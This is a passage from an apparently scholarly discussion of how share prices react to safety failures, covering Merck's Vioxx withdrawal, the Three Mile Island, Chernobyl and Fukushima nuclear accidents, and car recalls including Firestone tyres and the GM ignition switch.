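On these figures, the market overshot by about $6 billion. The overshoot may have been larger, because Rotthoff's profit estimate does not subtract taxes or the cost of marketing the drug. After tax at the rate of about 24% implied by his recall figures, the lost profits come to less than $9 billion. And if investors had already priced in some risk before the withdrawal, they must have expected a total loss of more than $26.8 billion.

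The table omits some costs, however. Merck had hoped for US approval of Arcoxia, a successor to Vioxx that it already sold in 47 other countries, but the FDA never approved it. The withdrawal may also have hurt sales of Merck's other drugs.

Investors also could not have known how well Merck would do in court. Rotthoff calculated that the first day's fall was consistent with Merck losing 28% of 10,000 cases at $5 million each, or 14% of them at $10 million each. Merck fought the early cases one by one, then settled tens of thousands of claims together for an average much closer to $100,000. The fall looks too large in hindsight, but it was reasonable because the lawsuits could have cost Merck far more.

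Rotthoff also asked whether Merck's shareholders gained from keeping Vioxx on sale after the VIGOR paper appeared in November 2000. He put the profits from those years at $12.7 billion and the market's estimate of the legal and reputational damage at $15.3 billion, and concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug earlier. But the recall and the lawsuits actually cost only about $9.2 billion, so the delay was profitable unless marketing costs and the harm to Merck's reputation came to at least $3.5 billion. If it was profitable, even a 27% fall in the share price was a weak deterrent to delaying a withdrawal.

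### What the courts decided investors knew

Shareholders sued Merck for fraud on November 6, 2003. They had two years to sue after discovering the facts, so the courts had to decide what investors could have known by November 6, 2001. Merck had defended Vioxx throughout, but it now argued that the public had received ample warning about the drug.

The district court agreed with Merck. *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. v. Richard Reynolds et al* (McMahon and Scott, 2010) quotes the court's finding that "an overwhelming collection of information signaling deceit" was already public. The appeals court reversed because nothing had yet given investors reason to suspect that Merck did not believe the naproxen hypothesis. *3rd Circuit Panel Reinstitutes Vioxx Action Against Merck* (Hamilton, 2008) reports that the one dissenting judge thought the FDA's letter was sufficient warning, regardless of how the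 share price or the analysts' ratings moved.

In April 2010 the U.S. Supreme Court also ruled for the shareholders in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Reynolds*. It held that the two-year period for suing begins only when investors discover, or a reasonably diligent investor would have discovered, the facts behind the fraud, including the intent to deceive. The D&O Diary's *U.S. Supreme Court Allows Merck Vioxx Securities Suit to Proceed* (2010) quotes the Court's conclusion that Merck had not shown that this happened before November 2001.

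The ruling is consistent with investors knowing about the heart risk. The Court noted that journalists and analysts had reported the VIGOR heart attacks in 2000 and had said that the naproxen hypothesis was unproved. If the market was efficient in the semi-strong sense, Merck's stock price therefore reflected both facts. It would have to reflect what Merck's scientists privately thought only if the market was efficient in the strong sense.

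Merck was more pessimistic in private than in public. On the day he saw the VIGOR data, Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, wrote that the heart problems were "mechanism based as we worried it was". In an early draft of the press release, Merck wrote that it was unclear which drug was responsible, but the final version left out the possibility that it was Vioxx. In December 2000 Scolnick said at a company briefing that the results were "unambiguously" due to naproxen. Merck replied in court that its scientists had come to believe the naproxen explanation after reviewing other data. Judge Chesler ruled that a jury could find fraud in the statements made after VIGOR, but not in those made earlier, when Merck had only a theory that Vioxx might be dangerous. Merck settled before trial.

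The $6.7 billion fall on November 1, 2004, is a rough measure of what this private information was worth. Vioxx was already off the market, and investors knew it was dangerous. That day they learned how hard Merck had fought to keep safety concerns from hurting sales, which made large damages more likely.

On October 25, 2000, while the public was still debating VIGOR, Scolnick sold 800,600 Merck shares at $85 each, for about $68 million. A pension fund that had bought shares the same day accused him of insider trading. Chesler allowed the claim to proceed, but no court decided whether it was true. Executives often sell shares for personal reasons, and a single sale more than seven months after VIGOR is weak evidence that he had another motive.

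### Other withdrawals and safety warnings

Studies of larger samples confirm that dangerous drugs cost shareholders money, but their findings about competitors differ. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, studied recalls shortly before the United States tightened its drug laws in 1962. Share prices fell at the companies responsible and across the industry, although sales of other drugs did not suffer. European companies that did little business in the United States were unaffected. This suggests that investors feared stricter American regulation more than a loss of public trust in medicines. The discussion of car recalls covers Jarrell and Peltzman's 1985 study of both drugs and cars.

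*Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda, 2002) examined withdrawals between 1966 and 1998 and found significant losses for shareholders when reports of harmful reactions appeared, and again when the company withdrew the drug. Investors therefore seem to respond to warnings, but a sample of withdrawn drugs cannot show whether they respond by the right amount, because it leaves out drugs whose warnings proved false.

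Losses were larger at smaller companies, presumably because a single drug made up more of their value. They were also larger when a company abandoned a drug in late-stage trials than when it withdrew one already on sale. A drug still in trials has most of its patent life ahead of it, so abandoning it loses more future profit. Competitors' shares rose significantly in the five days after a withdrawal, unlike in Dranove and Olsen's sample.

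Changes in sales partly explain how share prices react to drug withdrawals. Zhang, in *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure* (2006), counted 14 prescription drugs withdrawn in the United States since 1996 and analysed the two largest cases up to 2003, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol. Both withdrawals lowered the parent company's share price and the sales of its other drugs, while competing drugs sold more. Results for four smaller withdrawals were broadly similar. Competitors gain when patients switch to their products, but they can lose if investors suspect the same defect in those products or expect tighter regulation. Pfizer's share price may have stayed flat on the day of the Vioxx withdrawal because these effects cancelled out.

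The FDA can also leave a drug on sale but publish an advisory or require a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. Reason's *When the FDA Freaks Out About a Drug* quotes a study of advisories in which the companies' shares fell an average of 3% in three days and 11% in five. Competing drugs not covered by the advisory showed no change. Companies also spent less promoting a drug to doctors after an advisory or a required label change.

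Most of those losses came on the fourth and fifth days, which is suspicious because an advisory is public immediately. Merck's shares, by contrast, had almost reached their new level by the first trade after the withdrawal. Either investors were slow to understand the advisories, or unrelated bad news at a few companies pulled down the five-day average.

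## Nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

An accident at one American electric utility in the 1970s and 1980s brought the others no customers, because households could not change their supplier. The other utilities could still lose a great deal, since they ran similar reactors under the same regulator. By contrast, Airbus could expect orders when Boeing was in trouble, and Pfizer stood to gain patients when Merck withdrew Vioxx, although Pfizer's own drug might have had the same defect.

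A nuclear accident can lower share prices in three ways. The owner loses its reactor and must pay for the cleanup and any compensation. Every company with similar reactors loses value if the accident suggests that failures are more likely than investors had thought. Shares in any company with a reactor, even a safe one, can also fall if investors expect the government to respond with new rules, delays or closures.

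Three Mile Island in 1979 could affect American utilities' stock prices through all three channels. Chernobyl in 1986 damaged no American plant and involved a type of reactor that hardly any American utility used, so it could affect their stock prices mainly through regulation. Governments differed widely in their responses to Fukushima in 2011, so comparing stock prices across countries helps to separate investors' fear of accidents from their fear of regulation.

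### A valve that stuck twice

The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania belonged to General Public Utilities (GPU). Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. According to ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, nobody died or was injured.

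Almost the same thing had happened on September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. He proposed new instructions for operators, but the company had not sent them out when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

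Dunn's memo was private, but the Davis-Besse incident was public, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a report of it. An investor who read that report would have seen one shutdown among many. Rothwell (1989), in *Stock Market Reaction to Nuclear Reactor Failures*, studied automatic shutdowns after equipment failures between 1978 and 1985. Compared with a portfolio of nuclear utilities, the reactor owner's shares fell 0.24% after two trading days and rose 0.24% four trading days later. Rothwell attributes this to investors selling at first and buying again once they learned that the reactor was undamaged.

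The formula for warnings predicts this pattern when most warnings prove false. If a serious accident would halve the owner's value, a fall of 0.24% corresponds to an accident probability of about one in 200. That is much too high for a routine shutdown, which most reactors had several times a year, so part of the fall probably reflected repairs and lost output. Taken seriously, the Davis-Besse report might have justified a somewhat larger fall, but hardly one that would stand out from ordinary daily price movements.

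### What the accident cost GPU and other utilities

Linke and Zumwalt (1980) reported in *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* that GPU's share price fell by about half. In May 1979 the company cut its dividend and told shareholders that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped to pay for the accident. In *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983) put the expected cleanup cost at $975 million and calculated that GPU's cumulative abnormal return reached −121.6% after a year. The loss exceeds 100% because the figure adds weekly returns together instead of compounding them. If the loss were spread evenly over 52 weeks, compounding would give a fall of about 71% relative to the benchmark.

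The same study, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1986), found no abnormal return for GPU when it used a different method, which allowed GPU's beta to change after the accident and corrected for any tendency of one week's return to depend on the last. The study presents this result as a challenge to earlier work. However, the method looks for a constant weekly loss over the 60 weeks after the accident, so it could miss a single fall of half the company's value. A 50% fall averages 0.8% a week over that period, which is less than the uncertainty of about 1% in the average, because GPU's weekly volatility had risen to 7.9%.

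Other utilities lost much less. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) examined 83 of them. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) reports that the study found an average loss of 4% over five weeks, rising to 6.6% for companies with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power and 6.9% for those with Babcock & Wilcox reactors. Hill and Schneeweis (1983) compared monthly data for 34 nuclear utilities and 30 others, and found significant losses in March and April only for the nuclear group, according to *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy Stocks* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012).

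The similar losses of 6.6% and 6.9% suggest that investors expected the NRC to tighten its rules for all reactor owners. If investors had mainly feared a repeat of the same failure, owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors should have lost far more than owners of other reactors. But only a few companies owned Babcock & Wilcox reactors, so the true difference could be several percentage points. The NRC did tighten its rules for everyone. It also delayed certifying new reactors, and utilities abandoned several planned ones.

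Whether the industry's loss lasted is less clear. Linke and Zumwalt found that nuclear utilities' stock prices returned to their earlier relationship with other utilities' prices within six to eight weeks. Chen and colleagues found no persistent drift in either group over 60 weeks. Neither result contradicts Bowen and colleagues, whose figures stop after five weeks. Investors may have overreacted at first, or they may have stopped worrying too soon.

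Bond prices suggest that investors were worried partly about solvency. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) measured the extra yield that investors demanded for holding utilities' bonds. This premium rose across the industry, including at companies without reactors, but it rose more at companies with them. Among companies with reactors, the increase did not depend on how much nuclear power they had, whereas shareholders lost more at companies with a larger nuclear share.

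Davidson and Thornton (1985), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns*, found no significant stock losses among the insurance companies in the pool that insured American reactors. Private liability cover was limited to $160 million per reactor, and the pool's members shared the cost.

### Whether nuclear utilities became riskier

A one-time fall in price does not show whether investors also began to demand a higher return from nuclear utilities. They should demand one only if the shares' beta, or sensitivity to the overall market, has risen, because they can reduce the risk of an accident at one company by holding shares in many. A higher required return could also raise customers' electricity bills, because US regulators set prices high enough to give shareholders a fair return.

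Bowen and colleagues found that beta rose after the Three Mile Island accident, especially at companies with more nuclear capacity. The thesis *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors in the securities* of nuclear utilities reports the same pattern, with smaller increases at companies that had only planned reactors. It also notes that the NRC had ordered five reactors to shut down for a safety review two weeks before the accident, so a change in beta during March 1979 might be partly due to that order.

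Chen and colleagues found no significant change. They broke beta into its components:

beta = correlation with the market × (volatility of the share / volatility of the market)

The table compares the 60 weeks before the accident with the 60 weeks after it.

| Group | Correlation with the market | Weekly volatility | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 nuclear utilities | 0.61 → 0.35 | 1.1% → 2.1% | 0.35 → 0.35 |
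| 28 utilities without reactors | 0.70 → 0.39 | 1.0% → 1.9% | 0.37 → 0.35 |
| GPU | 0.46 → 0.23 | 1.8% → 7.9% | 0.44 → 0.86 |

The volatility of the nuclear utilities' stocks doubled, but their returns also became less closely tied to the market, and the two changes cancelled out. The same happened at utilities without reactors, so the accident is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve changed its policy and interest rates became much more volatile, which strongly affects stocks that investors buy for their dividends.

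However, the finding of no significant change is weak. The volatility figures imply an uncertainty of about 0.13 in the change in the nuclear group's beta, so a rise from 0.35 to 0.6 could have gone undetected. If investors demand 6% a year for bearing the risk of the whole market, a rise of that size would add 1.5 percentage points to the return they require from a nuclear utility. GPU's beta nearly doubled, but even that increase was not statistically significant.

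Investors may have made the adjustment earlier. Farber (1991), in *Nuclear Power, Systematic Risk, and the Cost of Capital*, found that utilities' betas rose when they adopted nuclear power, even before Three Mile Island, and that their cost of equity rose by an average of 0.8%. In Chen and colleagues' data, the nuclear group had a slightly lower beta than the other utilities before the accident. The two findings are compatible, because a utility's beta can rise when it adopts nuclear power and still be no higher than average. The evidence does not settle the dispute, but it is unlikely that the accident caused a large, lasting increase in beta.

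### Chernobyl and American utilities

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on Saturday, April 26, 1986, and the news reached American investors on Monday afternoon or Tuesday morning. Fields and Janjigian (1989), in *The effect of Chernobyl on electric-utility stock prices*, found that US utilities had significant abnormal losses over the next 20 days, with larger losses at nuclear companies. They found no change in risk, and neither did Aktar, who compared betas over 200 trading days on each side of the accident.

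A 1993 study by Rajiv Kalra, Glenn Henderson and Gary Raines found that, surprisingly, companies with a little nuclear power lost the most, more than those with a lot. Aktar's re-examination of 99 utilities explains this by separating out companies that were building reactors or already had problems with regulators, some of which had few reactors in operation. A company can appear in more than one row of the table.

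| Group of utilities | Companies | Abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear power | 37 | −0.24% (not significant) |
| Less than 20% nuclear | 11 | −1.59% |
| 20% to 40% nuclear | 13 | −1.91% |
| More than 40% nuclear | 6 | −2.64% |
| Reactor under construction | 27 | −4.50% |
| Already in trouble with regulators | 17 | −5.59% |

United Illuminating got only 8% of its power from reactors but had a large stake in Seabrook, an unfinished plant in New Hampshire. A reactor under construction exposed shareholders to regulation in a way that a working one did not, because new safety rules could delay it for years and state officials might then refuse to let the company recover the cost from customers. American utilities cancelled orders for 117 reactors between 1972 and 1990. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* explains that the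 accounting rules regulators chose determined how much of the loss fell on shareholders.

Aktar put the industry's total loss at more than $7 billion. The evidence for that total is weaker than Aktar implies, because all 99 companies shared one event date, so the same news could have moved them all. Ferstl and colleagues later measured an average correlation of 0.44 between the abnormal returns of American nuclear utilities. If the correlation was the same in 1986, and each share had daily noise of 1.2%, the industry's average loss of 2.12% would have a test statistic of only about −1.5. The differences between the groups are more reliable, because the effect of news that moves all utilities together largely cancels out when one group's returns are subtracted from another's.

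### Companies in trouble and reactors near cities

Utilities that were already in trouble lost about 2.4 percentage points more than otherwise similar companies after Chernobyl, and about 2.6 points more after Three Mile Island. Aktar took the list of troubled utilities from Value Line, a widely read investment survey, so investors had known about the troubles for some time. The extra loss could mean that investors had neglected safety information until an accident made them think about it, which would be evidence against semi-strong efficiency.

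A fall in share prices could also mean that an accident had made an old problem more expensive. The Seabrook nuclear plant could not open without an approved evacuation plan, and Chernobyl made approval harder to get. Shares in Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the plant's largest owner, fell 7.5% in the three days after the accident. In September 1986 the governor of Massachusetts, citing Chernobyl, refused to take part in planning the evacuation. The company went bankrupt in January 1988. Investors who sold just after the accident had good reason to, even if they had judged the company's chances correctly the week before.

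The group also combines disputes over safety with cases in which state officials were deciding how much of a reactor's cost customers should pay. Aktar's data cannot show which kind mattered more, so the extra loss is only partly evidence about safety.

The number of people living within ten miles of a company's reactors is a cleaner measure of danger. After Three Mile Island, each additional 100,000 people was associated with an extra loss of about 0.7%, a result significant only at the 10% level. After Chernobyl, the estimate was 0.1% to 0.3% and not significant. Aktar suggests that by 1986 investors expected regulation to affect all reactors equally. But the uncertainty in each estimate is 0.4% to 0.5%, so the two accidents may have had the same effect. Another limitation is that the population figures date from after 1990.

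### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a much more specific warning than GPU. In 2002 a Japanese government committee published an estimate that a major tsunami-causing earthquake had a 20% chance of striking somewhere along the trench off the Pacific coast within 30 years, and about a 6% chance of striking any particular stretch of it. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO applied the committee's scenario to the Fukushima Daiichi plant and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres, but the plant's defences were designed for 5.7 metres. Managers asked a civil engineering society to review the method and did not build a higher wall in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to its regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster, and the public learned of it that August.

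No published event study seems to cover TEPCO's shares in 2008, and such a study would probably find no reaction. TEPCO's calculation was private, so only the strong form of market efficiency implies that the share price reflected it. Even an investor who had seen the calculation would have had little reason to sell, because a 6% chance over 30 years of losing 80% of the company's value justifies a discount of less than 5%. The turmoil of the 2008 financial crisis would easily have hidden a fall that small.

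Investors had public evidence that TEPCO underestimated earthquakes. In July 2007, one shook the company's largest nuclear plant harder than its design allowed for and shut down all seven reactors. The earthquake made the committee's published estimate more relevant, but investors still lacked the engineering data they needed to work out the height of the wave at Fukushima.

### The fall in TEPCO's shares

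The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on Friday, March 11, 14 minutes before the Tokyo exchange closed. TEPCO's abnormal return that day was only −0.9%. The tsunami then cut the power to the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Ferstl and colleagues give the abnormal returns for the following week:

| Date | TEPCO | Tohoku Electric | Average of seven other nuclear utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
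| March 14 | −22.1% | −21.0% | −2.1% |
| March 15 | −21.0% | −16.9% | −7.3% |
| March 16 | −26.9% | +15.2% | +3.4% |
| March 17 | −13.0% | +8.4% | +5.0% |
| March 18 | +18.3% | −0.6% | −0.4% |

TEPCO's shares lost 54% of their value in the first week and 84% by April 6. They fell by the exchange's daily limit on each of the first three days, so the spread of the loss over those days is not evidence that investors reacted slowly. Shares in Tohoku Electric, which supplies the region that the tsunami struck, fell almost as far as TEPCO's on the first day, then recovered more than half of the loss as investors learned that Tohoku's reactors had survived.

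TEPCO's share price cannot measure the full cost of the Fukushima accident. The company was worth about ¥3.4 trillion beforehand, and in 2016 the government estimated the total cost of compensation, cleanup and dismantling the reactors at ¥21.5 trillion. Shareholders could lose no more than the value of their shares, so the price came to depend on how much the government would pay. On April 13, 2011, investors heard that the government might cap TEPCO's liability and make other nuclear utilities contribute. Relative to the market, TEPCO's shares rose 11.4% and the other eight utilities' shares fell by 2.1% to 4.2%.

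Shares in the seven undamaged utilities away from the disaster area had lost an average of only 1.3% by the end of the first week. Investors evidently did not expect Japan to keep reactors closed after they stopped for maintenance, but by May 2012 it had none in operation. As with the grounding of the 737 MAX, investors reacted quickly to the accident but badly underestimated the regulatory response.

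### The reaction abroad and the German phase-out

Investors' reactions varied widely by country. The table shows Ferstl and colleagues' average cumulative abnormal returns. Each French figure covers a single company, as does the Japanese figure for alternative energy.

| Country | Nuclear, first week | Nuclear, next four weeks | Alternative energy, first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −9.9% | −15.3% | +3.2% |
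| Germany | −6.4% | +1.2% | +39.6% |
| France | −6.3% | +3.7% | +13.4% |
| United States | −3.2% (not significant) | +1.3% (not significant) | −0.5% (not significant) |

Regulation seems to explain why stocks reacted differently in Germany and the United States. Investors in both countries learned the same thing about reactors from the accident, but only the German government promised at once to reconsider nuclear power. Shares in German solar companies rose by an average of 53% in a week, presumably because investors expected new policies to favour these companies.

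Among the American companies, Entergy's stock lost almost 10% in the first week, far more than the average. Entergy owned the Indian Point plant near New York City and several reactors of the same General Electric design as those at Fukushima. The stocks of PG&E and Edison International, the two large Californian utilities with reactors on the coast, lost 4% to 5%. These companies had the most obvious resemblance to TEPCO or the most people nearby, which suggests that investors were revising their estimates of the risk of accidents as well as the risk of regulation. But such explanations are easy to find after looking at the returns of 19 companies.

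Schug (2018), in *The Financial Impact of the Fukushima Reactor Meltdown on the Stock Returns*, tried to separate the effect of the accident from that of the German policy change. In October 2010 Germany had extended the lives of its 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. On March 14, 2011, the first trading day after the tsunami, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension for three months, which led to the closure of eight reactors. On May 30 she announced that all 17 would be closed by 2022.

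| Date | E.ON | RWE |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 (accident and suspension) | −3.93% | −3.62% |
| May 30 (phase-out) | −2.18% | −1.56% |

The March figures reflect both the accident and the suspension, so they do not isolate the effect of investors' fear of accidents. Over the first three days, the average abnormal return of nuclear companies elsewhere in the European Union was not significantly different from zero. The French company EDF lost 5.1%, but Spain's Iberdrola gained 3.5%, possibly because it also owned many wind farms. German policy therefore probably accounted for much of the fall at E.ON and RWE.

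The smaller fall in May is consistent with investors having already thought a phase-out likely. If the two falls together reflected the full cost of a phase-out, the March fall implies that investors put its probability at about two-thirds. That estimate is probably too high, since the accident itself must have caused some of the March fall. Schug estimated the total loss to shareholders of Germany's three listed nuclear companies at €6.9 billion.

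## Car defects and recalls

Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether share prices react to car recalls at all. Carmakers recall vehicles many times a year, so it should be much easier to measure what a safety defect costs shareholders in this industry than in nuclear power, where accidents are so rare that each study covers only one or two. In the United States, a carmaker must repair safety defects free of charge, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order it to do so.

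### The losses that Jarrell and Peltzman found

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied 116 large recalls by General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. They added up each company's abnormal returns from five trading days before the *Wall Street Journal* reported the recall to five days after. The company lost an average of 1.60% of its value. The average loss was 0.55% through 1974, which was not statistically significant, and 2.48% from 1975 to 1981.

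Over the whole period, shareholders lost about $200 per recalled car in 1981 prices, while GM spent only about $35 per car on its recalls in 1982. The gap was wider for drugs. In 32 drug recalls, the makers lost an average of 6.1% over ten trading days. That was about 12 times the direct cost, even though Jarrell and Peltzman assumed that every recalled package was worthless. They attributed the excess to lost goodwill but could not explain why it was so large.

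Some of the car results fit this explanation badly. If buyers were abandoning a recalled brand, its rivals should have gained, but in 1975–81 rivals lost 2.40%, almost as much as the company with the defect. Over the full period, GM lost more during its rivals' recalls than during its own. The percentage loss also did not increase with the number of cars recalled relative to the company's value.

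Recalls may have made investors expect stricter regulation of all carmakers. Alternatively, carmakers' shares may have been falling anyway because of foreign competition and pollution rules. Jarrell and Peltzman rejected the second explanation because the companies' abnormal returns averaged only about −0.5% over windows of the same length outside recall periods.

However, the windows were not independent. In the later years there were nine large recalls a year. If their dates were random, nearly four in ten windows would have overlapped with the window of a recall by one of the other two companies. Jarrell and Peltzman reported only four overlaps in the whole sample, so they presumably counted only overlaps between recalls by the same company. One bad fortnight for the industry could therefore be counted two or three times, and a "rival's" stock price might have been reacting to that company's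 own recall.

### What the re-examination changed

Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car data. According to Stephan's undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (2018), they reclassified some of the events and dropped recalls that fell within 120 days of another. These changes reduced the 63 recalls from 1975–81 to 29. The average loss fell from 2.48% to 0.31% and was no longer significant. Only one of the 29 recalls had a significant effect on its own, and rivals' stock prices did not react significantly.

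The 120-day rule must have applied to each company separately, because seven years can fit only about 21 gaps of that length. It therefore removed overlaps between recalls by the same company, but not necessarily between recalls by different companies.

The smaller sample also gives a less precise estimate. Jarrell and Peltzman's test statistics imply that noise in a single window was about 4.7%, so an average over 29 recalls has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The true effect could range from a 2% loss to a gain of more than 1%. That range excludes the 2.48% loss but includes the 1.60% loss for the full period. The re-examination shows that the larger estimate depended heavily on which recalls were included, but it doesn't rule out a loss to shareholders.

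### Larger and more recent samples

*Product Reliability and Firm Value* (Barber and Darrough, 1996) extended the evidence to 1992 and added the Japanese companies Honda, Nissan and Toyota. UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have Better Reliability Than U.S. Cars* reports that recalls led on average to notable losses for shareholders, which supports Jarrell and Peltzman, although more recent samples do not support them.

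| Study | Recalls | Period | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 116 | 1967–81 | −1.60% |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 | 1975–81 | −0.31% (not significant) |
| Barber and Darrough | Recalls by six carmakers | 1973–92 | Negative |
| Stephan | 201 | 1980–2016 | +0.30% (not significant) |
| Guo | 1,165 | 2000–21 | Negative (not significant) |

Stephan included only recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles and left out Chrysler, which changed owners several times. His estimate is precise enough to rule out an average loss of more than about 0.4%, but not to detect the direct cost of a typical recall. Repairing 750,000 cars at $100 each would cost $75 million, or 0.15% of the value of a $50 billion company. Guo (2023), a student essay, covered far more recalls at ten carmakers and also found no significant average effect.

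Stephan suggests that investors now expect recalls and have already priced them in. This can explain only a small part of the change. The ten carmakers in Guo's sample averaged about five recalls a year each, so the chance of a recall in any 11-day window was a little over 20%. Under the formula for warnings, the price should still fall by almost 80% of the cost when a recall comes. But investors may foresee a particular recall from complaints or an NHTSA investigation. They may also have heard the news before the dates Stephan uses, which come from NHTSA's records.

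Some recalls can also affect stock prices even when the average reaction is near zero. In Stephan's sample, 26 of the 201 recalls had a statistically significant five-day reaction, compared with about ten expected by chance. The 26 include two GM recalls for ignition faults and Toyota's recall of 4.4 million vehicles over their accelerator pedals.

Recalls of other products still seem to hurt shareholders. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* examined 1,460 US recalls of all kinds between 1990 and 2014 and found that companies' share prices fell significantly when recalls were announced. Rivals' share prices rose in the short term, contrary to what Jarrell and Peltzman found.

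### Three defects that stayed hidden for years

Most recalls concern minor faults that the company repairs soon after finding them. The table shows three much more serious defects that took years to become public.

| | Firestone tyres | GM ignition switch | Takata airbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early internal warning | 1996, complaints from Arizona state agencies | 2002, the switch fails GM's specification | About 2000, Takata falsifies test data |
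| Early public warning | February 2000, a Houston television report | 2005, newspaper car reviews | November 2008, Honda's first recall |
| First large recall | August 9, 2000 | February 13, 2014 | 2009, in stages |
| Price reaction | Down by more than half in four months | −5% on March 11, 2014 | Several large falls from April 2013 |
| Known cost | About $1 billion to Bridgestone and $3 billion to Ford | More than $2.6 billion in penalties and settlements | $1 billion criminal settlement, then bankruptcy |

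### Firestone tyres on the Ford Explorer

The tread on some Firestone tyres could peel away at high speed, especially in hot weather. Many of the tyres were on the Ford Explorer, a tall vehicle that could roll over when the driver lost control. In July 1998 an analyst at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, about 21 such failures, but the agency did not act. Ford began replacing tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999 without telling the agency. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2000, three months after a television report on the failures, and Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres that August. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths in the United States.

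Firestone belonged to Bridgestone, a Japanese company listed in Tokyo. According to the teaching site 1cademy, Bridgestone lost $9.2 billion in market value, more than half its total, in the four months after the recall. Even if the shares normally moved 2.5% a day, chance alone would typically move them only about 23% over four months, so the fall was too large to be chance. The total loss may be larger, because this figure leaves out any fall between the television report in February and the recall in August.

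The known costs were much smaller. Bridgestone's American subsidiary set aside about $750 million in 2000 for the recall and lawsuits, and Bridgestone paid Ford $240 million in 2005. Ford spent about $3 billion replacing another 13 million tyres in 2001. These figures leave out lost sales, which were considerable for Firestone. Firestone also stopped supplying Ford in 2001, after nearly a century.

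### Whether investors overreacted

Govindaraj, Jaggi and Lin (2004) concluded in *Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited* that investors overreacted. Bridgestone and Ford initially lost far more market value than the direct cost of the recall, close to a near worst-case estimate that included lawsuits, new regulation and lost sales. Both recovered their value as more information about the actual costs came out. Rival tyre makers and carmakers gained, probably because customers could switch to them.

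A recovery does not prove that the first reaction was a mistake. Suppose investors thought a defect equally likely to cost $4 billion or $10 billion. The company's value should then fall by $7 billion, and it would regain $3 billion if the lower figure proved right. As with Merck after the Vioxx withdrawal, the worst outcome may have been possible even though it did not happen. The size of the initial loss is stronger evidence of overreaction, because it was close to the worst case and investors should have priced the average outcome. But the worst case is the researchers' estimate, and investors in August 2000 could have imagined a worse one, such as the end of the Firestone brand.

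If investors regularly overreacted, share prices would recover on average across many recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman found no such recovery in the 50 trading days after drug recalls. *Security price reactions around product recall announcements* (Pruitt and Peterson, 1986) found that prices kept reacting for about two months after the first news, which suggests a slow response more than an excessive one. An economist at the Federal Trade Commission who commented on an early version of Jarrell and Peltzman's study thought overreaction was still possible. If prices took months or years to recover, the recovery would be very hard to detect, and buying the shares would bring only a modest extra return that other news could easily wipe out.

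Comparing a fall in price with the eventual cost can also mislead if researchers estimate that cost too early. Jarrell and Peltzman studied A.H. Robins, whose contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, injured and killed some of its users. The company lost about $150 million in market value in 1974. Jarrell and Peltzman projected its costs up to 1987 and calculated their 1974 value as $38 million, so the fall seemed about four times too large. Robins filed for bankruptcy in August 1985, two months after the study appeared, and later had to fund a trust of about $2.5 billion for the victims. At the 10% annual discount rate Jarrell and Peltzman used, that is equivalent to about $600 million in 1974, or four times the fall in market value.

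### The General Motors ignition switch

GM fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine, which also disabled the power steering and the airbags. The supplier's tests in 2002 showed that the switch did not meet GM's specification, but a GM engineer approved it anyway. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

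The first public warnings came in 2005, when newspaper reviewers reported that they could turn off a Cobalt by bumping the key, and GM told dealers to advise customers to take heavy objects off their key rings. Few readers would have realised that the airbags might fail in a crash if the engine was off. GM's investigators took years to make that connection, although a Wisconsin police officer had suggested it in a 2007 crash report.

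GM's bankruptcy in 2009 makes its share price useless for judging whether investors anticipated the scandal. The old shares became worthless, and the reorganised company sold new ones in November 2010 at $33 each. The shares that fell in 2014 were therefore not the ones investors held when they ignored the 2005 reviews.

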